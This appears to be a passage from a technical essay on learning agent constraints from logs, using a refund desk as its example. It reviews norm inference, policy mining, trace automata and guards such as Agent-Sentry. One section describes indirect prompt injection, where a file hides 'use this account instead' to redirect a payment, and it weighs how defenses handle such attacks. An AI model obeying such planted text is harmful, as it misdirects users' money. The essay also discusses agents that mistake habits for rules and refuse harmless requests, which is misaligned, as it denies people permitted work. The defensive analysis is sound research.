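| Dana | gives a reason | "under £50" | refund-desk role | request, look-up, successful check, refund |

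The rules an analyst can infer depend on which columns the log includes. Without the operator's name, the analyst can't tell a rule that thirty people follow from one person's habit. Without the amount, they can't detect the £50 limit. If the log omits authorisation, a £200 refund that a supervisor approved looks like a breach of that limit. If it omits the earlier steps, they can't check the "verify first" rule. If it omits the result of each call, a refund after a failed identity check looks just like Dana's.

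The desk's software can fill in some fields directly, such as the tool and the amount. Nguyen and colleagues use a language model to extract the rest from the text. They instruct it to write "unknown" when the event doesn't contain enough information to answer, though they note that it can still make mistakes. If Dana had already verified the customer by phone, the chat would contain no identity check, and recording "not verified" instead of "unknown" would report a breach that never happened.

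*Action-Based Conversations Dataset* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2021) provides a public collection of such records, with 10,042 chats in which paid workers played the customers and support staff of an online shop. The staff clicked buttons such as "Validate Purchase" and "Offer Refund", so the actions are already separate from the talk. Chats average about 22 turns but fewer than four actions. The staff followed a written manual, which required them to validate a purchase before offering a refund and to verify a customer's identity before resetting a password. A researcher could hide the manual and test whether a method recovers its rules. But only a fifth of the workers who took the qualifying quiz on the procedures passed it, so these chats probably contain fewer breaches than a real support desk's logs.

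Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies and concluded that a detailed log may still lack the evidence an analysis needs. The things they say a log can record include permission information, such as which actions the system would have allowed at that moment. This information is essential for inferring prohibitions, because an operator who could not have issued a refund did not choose to withhold it.

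### Counting opportunities

An opportunity is a case in which the shortcut was available and would have helped. Of 10,000 cases, there may be only 300 in which a customer wanted a refund, the refund tool worked before verification, and skipping verification would have saved time.

Let $p$ be the probability that an operator under no rule would take the shortcut at one opportunity. If each case is independent of the others, $n$ opportunities in a row without the shortcut have probability $(1-p)^n$. If a rule prohibits the shortcut and everyone obeys it, the same record has probability 1. Let $q$ be the prior, the probability that the analyst gave to the prohibition before looking at the log. Bayes' theorem then gives the posterior, the probability after looking:

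$$P(\text{prohibited}\mid\text{no shortcut in } n)=\frac{q}{q+(1-q)(1-p)^n}.$$

With a prior of 0.1, the results are:

| Shortcut probability $p$ | Opportunities $n$ | Chance of a clean record without a rule | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 300 | 0.002 | 0.98 |
| 0.02 | 50 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| 0.001 | 300 | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| 0.00001 | 10,000 | 0.90 | 0.11 |

To reach a posterior of 0.95, the analyst needs about 255 clean opportunities if $p$ is 0.02 and about 5,100 if it is 0.001.

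The last row could be an operator deleting a customer's entire purchase history, which hardly anyone would want to do even if it were allowed. Ten thousand cases without such a deletion raise the probability of a prohibition only from 0.10 to 0.11. Ordinary logs therefore provide almost no evidence of whether rules against rare, catastrophic actions exist, so someone has to state those rules explicitly.

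The assumption that cases are independent can also be badly wrong. Suppose $p$ is 0.02 because one operator in fifty always skips the check when free to do so, and the others never do. If six operators handled the 300 cases, the log contains six independent choices instead of 300. Without a rule, a clean record then has probability $0.98^6$, or 0.89, and the posterior is 0.11 instead of 0.98. An analyst should therefore count operators as well as cases, which is another reason to keep operators' names, or at least a code for each.

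### Estimating how often a free operator would take the shortcut

The shop can't estimate $p$ from the log alone, because every operator in it may have been following the rule. The best source is a record of the same work from before the rule existed. The shop could also look at new staff who haven't learned the rule yet, or at another branch without it.

If none of these exists, the shop can run a language-model agent in a sandbox, a copy of the desk's software with simulated customers and no real money. The shop instructs the agent to close cases quickly and doesn't mention the rule. The share of cases in which the agent refunds without verifying is an estimate of $p$.

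If the agent skips the check in 4 of 200 sandbox cases, the estimate of $p$ is 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.005 to 0.05. With 300 clean opportunities in the human log, the posterior is 0.33 at the lower end of that interval and very close to 1 at the upper end. Averaging over $p$, with all values equally likely before the test, gives a posterior of 0.92, compared with 0.98 if the analyst treats the estimate as exact.

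A larger sandbox test would reduce this uncertainty, but it wouldn't show whether the agent behaves like a human operator. An overly cautious model makes the estimate of $p$ too low, which hides a real rule. If the model is more reckless than any employee, the estimate will be too high, and the analyst would mistake ordinary carefulness for a prohibition. *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2016) addresses the same problem for software agents that join a group and have to work out its rules. It suggests that an observer with no other information may have to assume that the others are like itself. For the refund desk, I would treat this assumption as a last resort. Testing several agents with different instructions would at least give a range for $p$.

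### Other reasons an action may be missing

The formula compares only two explanations, that everyone obeys a rule against the shortcut and that operators are free to take it. Other explanations also predict logs in which the shortcut never appears.

If the refund button stays grey until the identity check succeeds, the operators had no opportunity to issue a refund before the check, and the log can't be used to infer what they would have done. Error messages from failed attempts help identify such blocks. The shop should still find out why the block exists, because an agent that calls the payment system directly could bypass it.

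Operators may also not have known about the shortcut. If the refund tool's option to skip verification is in a menu that nobody opens, skipping would be missing from the log even if it were allowed. Or the shortcut may not have been useful, for example because customers had already logged in and the check took one second. Interviews and timing data can help test both explanations.

Habit is harder to rule out as an explanation. Operators may verify first because their trainer did, even though nobody would object to a different order. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), which reviews work on identifying norms, distinguishes descriptive norms, which emerge from what agents do, from injunctive norms, which others explicitly reinforce. A log that records only actions shows descriptive norms. An agent that treats a habit as a prohibition will refuse harmless requests.

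Longer logs can't distinguish a prohibition from a block or fixed habit that would also prevent every shortcut. Suppose an analyst gives a prior of 0.1 to a prohibition, 0.1 to such a block or habit, and 0.8 to free operators who take a shortcut at each opportunity with probability $p=0.02$. After 300 opportunities with no shortcut taken, free operators are almost ruled out, but the prohibition has a posterior of only 0.50. It stays there however many such cases follow, because both remaining explanations predict them equally well, so the analyst needs a different kind of evidence to separate the two.

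### Rules that operators break

The opposite error occurs when operators routinely break a real rule. If we assume perfect compliance, one unverified refund reduces the rule's posterior probability to zero. Cranefield and colleagues avoid this by including a compliance rate $c$. In their model, an agent first decides whether to comply. If so, it picks among the plans that obey the rule. Otherwise, it picks among all plans as if the rule did not exist.

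For the refund desk, an operator under the rule then takes the shortcut with probability $(1-c)p$. If the log contains $k$ shortcuts in $n$ opportunities, the odds of the rule (its probability divided by the probability that there is no rule) change by the factor

$$(1-c)^k\left(\frac{1-(1-c)p}{1-p}\right)^{n-k}.$$

Each breach is evidence against the rule, and each opportunity without a breach is weak evidence for it. With $p=0.02$, 300 opportunities and one breach, a prior probability of 0.1 that the rule exists rises to 0.31 if the analyst assumes 99% compliance, and to 0.72 if the analyst assumes 90%. The posterior is higher at 90% because a breach is less surprising in a group that often ignores its rules.

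But poor compliance also makes the log less informative. If operators obey the rule only half the time, the expected number of occurrences over 300 opportunities is three with the rule and six without it. Even if the action occurs exactly three times, and the analyst knows the compliance rate, the posterior probability that the rule exists is only 0.22. A rule that operators widely ignore looks much like no rule, and an agent trained on their behaviour will ignore it too.

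### Corrections, reversals and stated reasons

People often react when someone breaks a rule, which helps to distinguish a prohibition from a habit. Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues (2013), in *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies*, built an algorithm on this idea. In its simulated park, agents move, eat and sometimes litter, and a few agents punish those who litter. An observer can recognise a punishment but doesn't know the reason for it.

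When the observer sees a punishment, it looks at the punished agent's last few actions. In one example, it considers three events before each of ten punishments. Eating and littering each occur before all ten, and moving occurs before four. With a threshold of 50%, eating and littering both become candidate prohibitions, as do the sequences "eat, then litter" and "litter, then eat". The observer then asks another agent whether each candidate is a real norm. Eating is harmless, but the observer can't tell this from the punishments alone, because agents in the park eat before they litter.

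At the refund desk, `look_up_order` would come before every correction for the same reason. An analyst could rule it out as the prohibited action, without asking anyone, by comparing corrected cases with uncorrected ones, where look-ups are just as common. The method of Savarimuthu and colleagues counts only the events before punishments, so it doesn't make that comparison.

"Verify first" poses a further difficulty because the operator's mistake is an omission. Before a correction, the log contains a look-up and a refund, so the algorithm could propose banning refunds. The paper restricts this algorithm to prohibited events and treats missing obligatory events as a separate problem. One solution is to define "refund without an earlier successful check" as an event when preparing the log. The algorithm can then find it, but someone has to think of it in advance.

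Asking others can be a fast way to identify a norm. In a simulation with 100 agents, four of them punishers, every agent had identified the norm by step 91 when agents could confirm it only with a punisher, and within seven steps when they could ask anyone who already knew it. A shop with a list of candidate rules can likewise ask experienced operators about each one.

A lack of corrections may mean that nobody is enforcing the rule or that everyone has accepted it, as Savarimuthu and colleagues point out. In *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition*, Oren and Meneguzzi argue that learning from violations is difficult or impossible when agents mostly comply, so they look for situations that agents avoid. Cranefield and colleagues use both violations and avoidance as evidence. Their model assumes that a punishment unrelated to any rule follows each step with probability 0.01, and that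 observers notice 99% of violations and punish 99% of those they notice.

With these numbers, a correction is about 98 times more likely after a breach of a real rule than after a permitted action. In the earlier example with one breach and 99% compliance, a correction of that breach raises the posterior from 0.31 back to 0.98. Supervisors at a real desk see far fewer cases. If they correct only a tenth of the breaches, a correction is about 11 times more likely if the rule exists than if it doesn't, and the posterior rises to 0.83.

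Cranefield and colleagues tested their method on a random network of 35 points, with rules about which points an agent must visit or avoid. They compared this combined method with the earlier methods that used only punishments or only avoidance. After observing 20 routes, with violations in 1% of cases, an agent using the combined method accepted 96% of the allowed routes. The punishment-based method accepted 5% and the avoidance-based method none, because both inferred so many rules that they blocked nearly everything. The combined method still accepted 74% when every observed agent ignored the rules.

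However, only 57% to 67% of the routes that the agent chose under the combined method obeyed the real rules, which is too low a rate for a refund desk. The test also favoured the method, because the researchers generated the routes with the same model of choice that the method assumes.

Real corrections rarely follow a mistake as quickly as in these simulations. Cranefield and colleagues assume that punishment comes immediately after the violation, but a supervisor may notice a bad refund only in the monthly accounts. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (2021) gives the example of disapproving of someone with chocolate all over their face without having seen them eat it. An analyst should therefore link corrections to cases by order number rather than searching only the last few events. The same paper treats each chance to approve or disapprove as a sanctioning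 opportunity. A supervisor's silence can count as approval only if the log shows that the supervisor saw the case.

Reversals provide similar evidence. If an operator cancels a refund two minutes after issuing it and then verifies the customer, the order of steps probably mattered, although the operator may have mistyped the amount. A stated reason is often clearer evidence. An operator who writes "I can't refund this until I've checked who you are" knows about the shortcut and is less likely to be acting out of habit. But "the system won't let me" may refer to a technical block or a rule, or it may be an excuse to end an argument. Formal approvals and rejections are stronger evidence still, and a later section covers how to learn from them.

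### Access-control mining from sparse logs

Computer-security researchers have worked for years on a closely related problem called policy mining, in which they try to recover a company's access-control rules from records of who used what. These rules determine which employees may do what with which files or systems. In attribute-based access control, the rules refer to properties such as a person's department instead of naming individuals.

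In *Mining Attribute-Based Access Control Policies from Logs*, Xu and Stoller (2014) presented what they believed was the first algorithm for doing this. They note that a log gives only a lower bound on people's permissions, since nobody uses every permission they have. A policy that allowed only the recorded actions would be too strict, so the algorithm must also allow some that were not recorded. It starts from a recorded action, replaces specific people and files with general relationships, and then merges and simplifies the resulting rules. Its score penalises long policies, permissions that don't appear in the log, and recorded actions that the policy would forbid.

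One of their examples has three log entries. A lecturer adds a score to a course's gradebook and reads a score from it, and a teaching assistant adds a score. The algorithm concludes that anyone who teaches the course may both add and read scores. The true policy does allow teaching assistants to read scores, although none had done so in the log. If the university had barred them from reading scores, the algorithm would have inferred the same rule from these entries, and the rule would have been wrong.

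Xu and Stoller tested the algorithm on artificial logs generated from known policies. When the log contained every permitted action at least once, the algorithm recovered all four of their hand-written policies exactly. When the log contained 60% of the permitted actions, the overlap between the mined and true permissions averaged 0.95, compared with 0.6 for a policy that allows only what the log contains. Fewer than 3% of the permissions the algorithm granted were wrong. They considered logs with less than 90% of the permitted actions to be severe stress tests.

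*Preventing privilege abuse using policy analysis and policy mining* (Cotrini Jimenez, 2019) examined real logs from a large Swiss university and from Amazon, which were much sparser. Each contained less than 10% of the possible requests, and the system had approved more than 95% of the recorded ones. On such logs, policies from Xu and Stoller's method allowed almost none of the requests they should have allowed. Policies from some other methods allowed more than 10% of the requests they should have refused. Adjusting those methods' settings brought that share close to zero, but the policies then allowed fewer than 40% of legitimate requests.

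An example in the thesis shows how a rule can become too permissive. An organisation has 48 users, and the log records who has asked for a particular permission. Twelve of the 16 French users have received it, as have 8 of the 12 engineers. Standard measures therefore score the rule "all French users may have it" higher than "all engineers may have it". But the first rule would also cover the four French technicians, who are the only French users without the permission and have never asked for it.

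The solution, which Cotrini, Weghorn and Basin (2018), in *Mining ABAC Rules from Sparse Logs*, first published, is to judge a rule by its weakest part. The confidence of a rule is the share of the possible requests it covers that the log shows as approved. The reliability of a rule $r$ is the lowest confidence among the rule and its narrower versions, as long as they cover at least $T$ possible requests:

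$$\mathrm{Rel}_T(r)=\min_{r'}\ \mathrm{Conf}(r\wedge r').$$

Here $r\wedge r'$ is the rule with an extra condition, such as "French and a technician". With $T=4$, the rule for French users has a reliability of 0 because of the technicians. The rule for engineers has a reliability of 0.5 because half of the American engineers have received the permission. In the tests, an algorithm that selects rules by reliability wrongly allowed almost no requests, and in most cases it allowed more than 80% of legitimate ones.

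The four missing technicians are still only weak evidence of a prohibition. A third of all users have received the permission. If technicians were as likely as other users to need it, all four would be missing with probability 0.20, and a prior probability of 0.1 that a rule excludes them would rise only to 0.36. Cotrini Jimenez withholds the permission anyway, because people who lack access they need will complain, while excessive access can go unnoticed until someone abuses it. A shop can similarly have its agent send an unfamiliar kind of refund to a person without recording that the refund is prohibited.

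Sparse logs also make over-permissive rules hard to detect in testing. The usual test is to check the mined policy against a held-out part of the log. But employees mostly request what they are allowed to have, so that part contains few requests that a good policy should refuse. Cotrini Jimenez therefore also tests policies on requests that don't appear in the log. In 80% of cases, this led to policies at least as accurate as those chosen by the usual test, and in most cases accuracy improved by at least 30%.

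Xu and Stoller's access-control mining algorithm ignores the order of log entries, so at a refund desk it could learn that staff may issue refunds but not that they must verify the customer first.

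## Learning the permitted range from successful runs

To infer a prohibition from a gap in the logs, an analyst has to estimate how often operators would have taken the shortcut if they were free to. A shop can avoid that estimate by defining a permitted range, the set of behaviours that resemble past acceptable runs, and stopping anything outside it.

An agent restricted only by a list of prohibitions can still take harmful actions that nobody thought to list. A permitted range instead allows only actions that resemble past ones, so its typical error is to block an acceptable action. A permitted range is suited to preventing rare disasters, such as deleting a customer's purchase history, because no past run contains them.

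The difficulty is deciding what makes a new run similar enough to the recorded ones. Mark Gold showed in 1967 that positive examples alone are not generally enough to identify a language. The same holds for a set of acceptable runs, because no acceptable run will contradict a guess that is too wide. The narrowest guess accepts only the recorded runs, which is the degenerate maximum-likelihood answer, and the widest accepts everything. A method has to settle between these by ignoring some of the differences between runs.

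### Automata built from tool calls

Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, turn logs into a finite automaton, the kind of machine that kept track of verification in the temporal-logic method. They build it as follows:

1. Map each message to a symbol. A tool call becomes the name of its function, without the arguments. A message without a call becomes a symbol for its sender and type.
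2. Arrange the sequences of symbols in a prefix tree, where runs share a branch until they first differ. The tree accepts only the recorded runs and their beginnings.
3. Merge all the points in the tree that follow the same symbol. The automaton now has one state per symbol plus a start state, and it lets one symbol follow another if that happened anywhere in the data.
4. Remove any transition that occurred only once, unless it is the only way out of its state.

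Suppose some refund operators look up the order and then verify the customer, while others verify first. Both orders are acceptable, so the log contains many copies of "look up, verify, refund" and of "verify, look up, refund". The automaton gets the transition from the start to a look-up from the first sequence, and the transition from a look-up to a refund from the second. It therefore accepts "look up, refund", even though no operator ever skipped verification.

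The merge causes this because it keeps only the latest step. The shop can fix this by using two symbols for a look-up, one for before a successful identity check and one for after. The table shows how each version handles four new cases.

| New case | Plain symbols | Symbols that record verification |
|---|---|---|
| Look up, refund, with no identity check | Allowed | Blocked |
| Look up, verify, look up the customer's other order, refund it | Allowed | Allowed |
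| Look up, verify, look up a stranger's order, refund it | Allowed | Allowed |
| Look up, verify, then refund two broken items one after the other | Blocked | Blocked |

The fourth case is legitimate, but no earlier run had two refunds in a row. The third case is theft, but it consists entirely of familiar steps and has the same symbols as the harmless second case. The repair also assumes that someone already knows verification matters, which the shop hoped to learn from the log.

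Treating customers' messages as symbols too adds another problem, because the step just before a refund will often be "customer writes something". The automaton then allows any call that has ever followed a customer's message, so it can miss a skipped check even if every operator worked in the same order.

Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues tested the method on twelve public collections of agent traces, building each automaton from 80% of the runs and replaying the rest. The automata had between 7 and 43 states, and on average at least 99.7% of the steps in the new runs fitted them. On the eight collections of real runs with outcome labels, the automata rejected every random sequence and at least 99.9% of shuffled runs. Shuffled runs are easy to reject because shuffling a long run almost always creates a pair of steps that never occurred together. Runs with a single step deleted, which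 are closer to a skipped identity check, were detected least often. The automata rejected between 61% and 98% of them, depending on the collection, with the lowest rate in customer service for a telecoms company.

The researchers built these automata from both failed and successful runs, and could not tell the two apart by replay alone. To predict failure, they had to train a classifier on runs with known outcomes, which a team with only acceptable runs can't do. Such a team could still build an automaton from those runs, and in some settings this would narrow the permitted range a lot. In one set of coding tasks, according to the web version of *Automata from Agent Traces*, successful runs used only 9 of the automaton's 25 states, while failed runs used all of them. This may not carry over to an operator who skips a check, because skipping it finishes the job quickly, whereas a coding agent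 that fails usually wanders. Automata may be more useful for understanding agents than for restricting them. *ATLAS* (2026) uses them to understand an agent that looks for security holes.

### Steps that every passing run shares

A different approach is to identify the steps that successful runs require. *Learning Correct Behavior from Examples* (Sharma, Mittal and Hu, 2026) does this with dominator analysis, a technique from compiler design. In a graph of possible routes, state A dominates state B if every route from the start to B goes through A.

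Their method needs two to ten runs known to be correct, each recorded as a series of screenshots. Software compares the screenshots, and a language model settles unclear cases, such as whether a different timestamp matters. Matching screens become a single node in a graph, so the runs merge wherever they coincide. The method then works back from the successful end state through the states that dominate it, meaning those that every path from the start to that end state passes through.

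In the researchers' example, an agent opens the code editor VS Code and searches for some text. Every successful run goes through the editor's main window, so that state is essential. A loading screen appears in only some of the runs, so it is optional. A new run passes if it contains all the essential states in the right order and ends in the right state.

If every training run at a refund desk goes "look up, verify, refund", with some unrelated steps in between, all three steps count as essential. A run that skips verification fails, but extra steps never count against a run. "Look up, refund, verify, refund" passes because it contains the three essential steps in order, even though the agent issued the first refund before verifying the customer. A run in which the agent also emails the customer's address to a stranger passes too. The method produces only a list of steps the agent must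 take at some point, so it can't prohibit any other action.

Even the requirement to verify can disappear if operators do the lookup and the verification in either order. If each screen shows only the result of the latest step, the merged graph again contains the route "look up, refund", so verification no longer dominates the refund. If the screen keeps showing a "verified" badge, both sequences lead to a screen with the order and the badge, and that screen is essential.

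With so few runs, the method can also turn habits into requirements. Suppose operators add a courtesy note in 80% of runs. The probability that all three training runs include a note is 0.51, and if they do, the method would reject every later run without one. With ten training runs, the probability falls to 0.11.

Sharma and colleagues tested the method on one artificial problem, a VS Code extension that was missing from some runs. They trained on 3 passing runs and tested on 25 more, of which 11 were correct, 11 failed because the extension was missing, and 3 failed because the agent made a mistake. The method judged all 25 correctly, while the agent's own reports of success or failure were 82% accurate. It was worse at explaining failures, identifying the cause in 8 of the 11 missing-extension runs and 1 of the 3 agent mistakes. With only 25 test runs, a perfect score is still compatible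 with an error rate of about 11%. A more important limitation for inferring constraints is that none of the failures was a forbidden shortcut.

### Checking what the calls contain

The automaton accepts the stolen refund in the table because its symbols leave out the arguments. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) includes them. It first learns from normal runs the order in which an agent uses its tools. A language model then summarises which arguments go with which action, for example that patients with knee or arm pain go to orthopaedics. A new run must follow the learned order and then meet the conditions on the arguments.

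They tested this on two simulated agents, one for sorting clinic patients and one for company purchasing. Each had 1,300 normal runs and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal runs used a familiar sequence of tools with the wrong content, the equivalent of sending a patient with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat specialist. With DeepSeek-V3 as the language model, the method caught 148 of the clinic's 150 abnormal runs with familiar sequences, while the same model without the learned profile caught 113. The reported precision and accuracy imply that the method also flagged about 10 of 300 normal runs in the clinic and about 21 of 300 in purchasing.

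A profile of normal runs can therefore detect some harm made of familiar steps, such as pairing a foot complaint with an ear specialist, because the mismatch is visible. An unverified refund may be harder to detect because its order number and amount can be ordinary.

### Agent-Sentry

Sequeira, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, look at where each argument came from. Their target is indirect prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in an email, file or web page that the agent will read. Whenever the agent proposes an action with outside effects, such as a payment, the system takes up to four steps:

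1. It records the source of each argument. The agent has to report whether a value came from the user's request, from a trusted tool or from text that outsiders can write, and whether it copied, derived or made up the value.
2. It classifies the call as allowed, blocked or ambiguous from these sources and the preceding calls. One version uses XGBoost, a standard method that combines many small decision trees, with 17 numerical features. The other combines 11 hand-written tests into rules. One test is whether every sensitive value appears word for word in the user's request.
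3. If the call is ambiguous, it compares sensitive values such as account numbers with an allowlist of values from earlier benign runs. Known values from trusted sources can go ahead.
4. It sends whatever remains to a language-model judge, which compares the action with the user's request and with an excerpt of the text that supplied the value.

For example, a user writes "pay the bill from bills.txt", and the file contains an account number the agent has never used. Steps 2 and 3 can't determine whether to allow the payment. The judge should allow it because the user asked for it, unless the number comes from a sentence such as "use this account instead". A forged invoice that looks just like a real one contains no such sentence, and the researchers acknowledge the judge won't reliably catch it.

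Agent-Sentry describes its system as learning its limits from legitimate runs, but it also uses labelled attacks to fit step 2. The XGBoost version trains on both benign and malicious actions. In the rule-based version, a blocking rule must match a minimum number of malicious actions and no benign ones. Only the allowlist comes from benign runs alone. The rule-based version also allows any call that matches none of its rules, as a list of prohibitions would. Agent-Sentry therefore combines learning what is permitted with learning what is prohibited, and its results don't show how well learning from successful runs alone would work.

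The tests used seven simulated agents from two public benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn, which cover work such as banking and shopping. The benchmarks' original tasks produced only 126 benign traces and 544 successful attacks, so a language model wrote more tasks for the same agents. These produced 3,299 benign traces and 2,081 attacks. Each cell below gives the share of attacks blocked, then the share of benign runs allowed.

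| Fitted on | Tested on | Rules | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks | Other new tasks | 95.3%, 89.3% | 96.8%, 96.4% |
| Original tasks | Other original tasks | 93.2%, 87.1% | 91.2%, 69.1% |
| New tasks | Original tasks | 95.0%, 79.1% | 90.9%, 64.4% |
| Original tasks | The same original tasks | 94.3%, 95.1% | not reported |

The paper's headline result is the last row, with 94.3% of successful injections blocked and 95.1% of benign runs allowed (the paper also gives the second figure as 95.4%). For that test, the researchers fitted the rules and the allowlist to the same traces they tested on, to make a fair comparison with two other defences whose policies draw on the full specification of the benchmark. A shop can't fit its rules to future runs, so the other rows are better guides to what it should expect. All the tests replayed recorded attacks, so no attacker could adapt to the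 defence.

### Planted instructions and the agent's own shortcuts

Agent-Sentry's main signal is that an injected action takes at least one value from text that an outsider could have written. An agent that skips verification to save time doesn't produce this signal, because the order number and the amount can come from the shop's own database. One of the 11 tests warns when a step that usually precedes an action is missing, but only if that step normally supplies a value the action uses. An identity check supplies no value to `issue_refund`, so skipping it wouldn't trigger the warning.

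The researchers also assume that the user is trustworthy, which is reasonable when people ask an agent to pay bills from their own accounts. At a refund desk, the request comes from a customer whose identity is in doubt. If the shop treats the customer as the user, the judge will classify a refund without verification as serving the user's request. If it treats customers' messages as outside text, every order number a customer types comes from an untrusted source, and ordinary refunds start to resemble attacks.

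These experiments are good evidence that knowing where an argument came from helps detect planted instructions. They provide little evidence about constraints, because none of the attacks was a shortcut the agent chose itself.

### A tight range and new legitimate work

The third row of the table shows the results when the agents and tools stayed the same but people phrased legitimate requests differently. In the new tasks, users mostly named at least one sensitive detail, such as the account to pay. In the original tasks, they left all such details to a file or message, so harmless runs had the same structure as injections. Some runs also used tools in unfamiliar sequences. As a result, the XGBoost version stopped more than a third of the benign runs, and the rules stopped about a fifth.

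Stricter defences can block even more benign runs. On the original tasks, CaMeL, which fixes a plan from the user's request before the agent reads any outside text, blocked 99.3% of attacks but allowed only 31.0% of benign runs. Progent, which checks calls against policies written in advance, blocked 88.4% of attacks and allowed 93.7% of benign runs, but on the new tasks it allowed only 69.2% of benign runs. One reason is that the same email address was a legitimate recipient in some tasks and the attacker's chosen recipient in others, so a list of permitted addresses could not stop those attacks without also blocking legitimate work.

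Narrowing an agent's access task by task has a similar limit. *PRISM* (2026) removes tools that a task doesn't need, which reduced the share of cases with a high-risk action from 58.2% to 6.1%. The remaining failures were concentrated in tasks that need permission to change data, as refunds do.

False alarms matter more when harmful cases are rare. Suppose 10 of a shop's 10,000 cases are harmful, and its system blocks 93.2% of harmful cases and 12.9% of acceptable ones, as Agent-Sentry's rules did on other original tasks. The system would stop about nine harmful cases and raise about 1,290 false alarms. If each alarm only sends the case to a person, the shop might accept this for large refunds but is unlikely to accept it for every refund.

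Sequeira and colleagues suggest regularly updating the system with newly observed runs. For a shop, this works only if someone reviews the cases. A blocked request never finishes, so it can't become an example of a successful run unless a person approves it. If the shop counts every closed case as a success, the next update will also extend the permitted range to include any breach that wasn't blocked.

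## Learning prohibitions from labelled traces and approval decisions

When a supervisor rejects a refund that the system has held for review, the shop gets an example of a prohibited action, which successful runs can't provide. With enough of these labels, the shop no longer has to infer the prohibition from the absence of such refunds in the logs. It still has to turn the labels into a rule that covers new cases, and the rule will be wrong if the labels are.

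### Repairing rules with counterexamples

*AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts with expert-written rules and uses labelled traces to repair them. Each rule combines predicates, which are yes-or-no tests on an event, such as whether a command deletes files or whether a file is temporary. A rule fires on an event if its whole condition is true, and AutoSpec classifies a trace as unsafe if any rule fires on any of its events. People label whole traces because reviewers often know that a run went wrong but not which step caused the problem.

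AutoSpec then looks for counterexamples, which are traces on which the rules and the labels disagree. A false alarm means that a rule is too broad, and a missed violation means that the rules are too narrow. The method edits the rules to fix these errors, looks for new counterexamples, and repeats until the rules stop improving. Computer scientists call this cycle counterexample-guided inductive synthesis and mostly use it to generate programs.

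AutoSpec has four ways to edit a rule, shown here with rules that block actions at the refund desk:

| Edit | Blocked before | Blocked after | What it reduces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a condition | Any refund | Any refund over £50 | False alarms |
| Add an exception | Any refund | Any refund, unless the customer was verified earlier | False alarms |
| Remove a condition | Unverified refunds over £50 | Unverified refunds | Missed violations |
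| Add a branch | Unverified refunds | Unverified refunds, and unverified vouchers | Missed violations |

Each of the two test domains has 16 to 24 predicates, so trying every combination of edits would take too long. AutoSpec narrows the search with inductive logic programming, a branch of machine learning that learns logical rules from examples. The solver receives a list $B$ of facts about which predicates are true at each event, a set $E^+$ of traces that the answer must cover and a set $E^-$ that it must not. It looks for a hypothesis $H$ such that

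$$B\cup H\models e\;\text{ for every } e\in E^+,\qquad B\cup H\not\models e\;\text{ for every } e\in E^-,$$

where $\models$ means "logically implies". Here $E^+$ contains the missed violations and $E^-$ the false alarms, and the solver prefers the hypothesis with the fewest predicates.

AutoSpec uses the hypothesis's predicates to propose edits to the existing rule, rather than adopting the hypothesis as the new rule. If a predicate helps to cover a missed violation, AutoSpec tries it in a new branch or tries removing a condition. If it helps to exclude a false alarm, AutoSpec tries it as a condition or an exception. AutoSpec builds several candidate rule sets this way, some combining edits, tests each on all the labelled traces, and keeps the best.

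The paper's worked example uses 10 unsafe and 15 safe traces from an agent that runs scripts. The starting rule flags every network call.

1. The rule wrongly flags nine safe scripts that run a package manager, a program that downloads and installs other software. The predicate `is_pkg_mgr` separates these from the unsafe scripts, so AutoSpec adds it as an exception. Precision, the share of flagged traces that really are unsafe, rises to 0.75.
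2. The rule still misses one script that steals credentials. This script reaches the network by starting another program, so the test for network calls doesn't notice it. The solver finds that the script reads credentials and contacts an outside host, while the false alarms do neither. AutoSpec adds this pair of tests as a new branch.

The repaired rule flags an event if

$$(\text{net\_call}\wedge\neg\,\text{is\_pkg\_mgr})\;\vee\;(\text{rd\_cred}\wedge\text{ext\_host}).$$

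This rule catches all 10 unsafe scripts, but it also flags at least three safe ones. After the first repair, the rule caught nine unsafe scripts with a precision of 0.75, so it also flagged three safe scripts, and adding a branch can't remove those false alarms.

The exception for package managers goes beyond what the labels establish. Package managers can install malicious software, and the rule now ignores their network calls unless the second branch applies. AutoSpec accepts the exception because none of the 25 traces contradicts it.

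The second repair has a similar weakness. The published example gives the solver the missed script and two false alarms, and "reads credentials" is enough to separate the script from the false alarms. A solver designed to find short rules should return that condition alone, which would also block a script that logs in to the company's own database. To learn that the outside host matters, AutoSpec needs a safe trace that reads credentials and sends nothing outside. A refund desk would likewise need labels for acceptable cases that come close to a violation, such as a refund to a customer who failed the identity check once and then passed it.

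The example is also unclear about timing. Ma and colleagues define a rule as a test on one event, but their script reads the credentials and contacts the host at different steps. If both tests must be true at the same step, the new branch misses the script it was meant to catch. If they can be true at any two steps, the branch also flags a script that contacts an outside host and later reads a password for local use. AutoSpec allows predicates that look back over the case, such as "identity verified earlier", and a shop can avoid this problem by using them.

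### Testing the AutoSpec results

Ma and colleagues tested AutoSpec on 191 traces of an agent running Python code and 100 traces of simulated household robots. The 91 unsafe code traces come from a benchmark of risky programs, and a language model generated the 100 safe ones. In 52 of the robot traces, the robot does something unsafe, such as carrying liquid near electronics. AutoSpec started from expert rules written in AgentSpec, a language for agent rules. Ma and colleagues mainly compared it with a language model that classified each trace after seeing five labelled examples of each class.

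The main measure is F1, which combines precision $P$ with recall $R$, the share of unsafe traces that the rules catch:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

| Method | Code: false alarms, missed violations | Code: F1 | Robots: false alarms, missed violations | Robots: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert rules | 31, 1 | 0.698 | 0, 35 | 0.493 |
| Language-model classifier | 0, 12 | 0.813 | 9, 4 | 0.881 |
| AutoSpec without logic programming | 0, 26 | 0.480 | 0, 26 | 0.667 |
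| AutoSpec | 2, 0 | 0.980 | 4, 3 | 0.933 |

The expert rules flagged too much for code and too little for robots, and AutoSpec appears to correct both problems. However, some of the reported figures are inconsistent. The counts for code imply that the test contained 38 unsafe traces. Catching all 38 with two false alarms gives a precision of 0.950 and an F1 of 0.974, but the stated values are 0.960 and 0.980.

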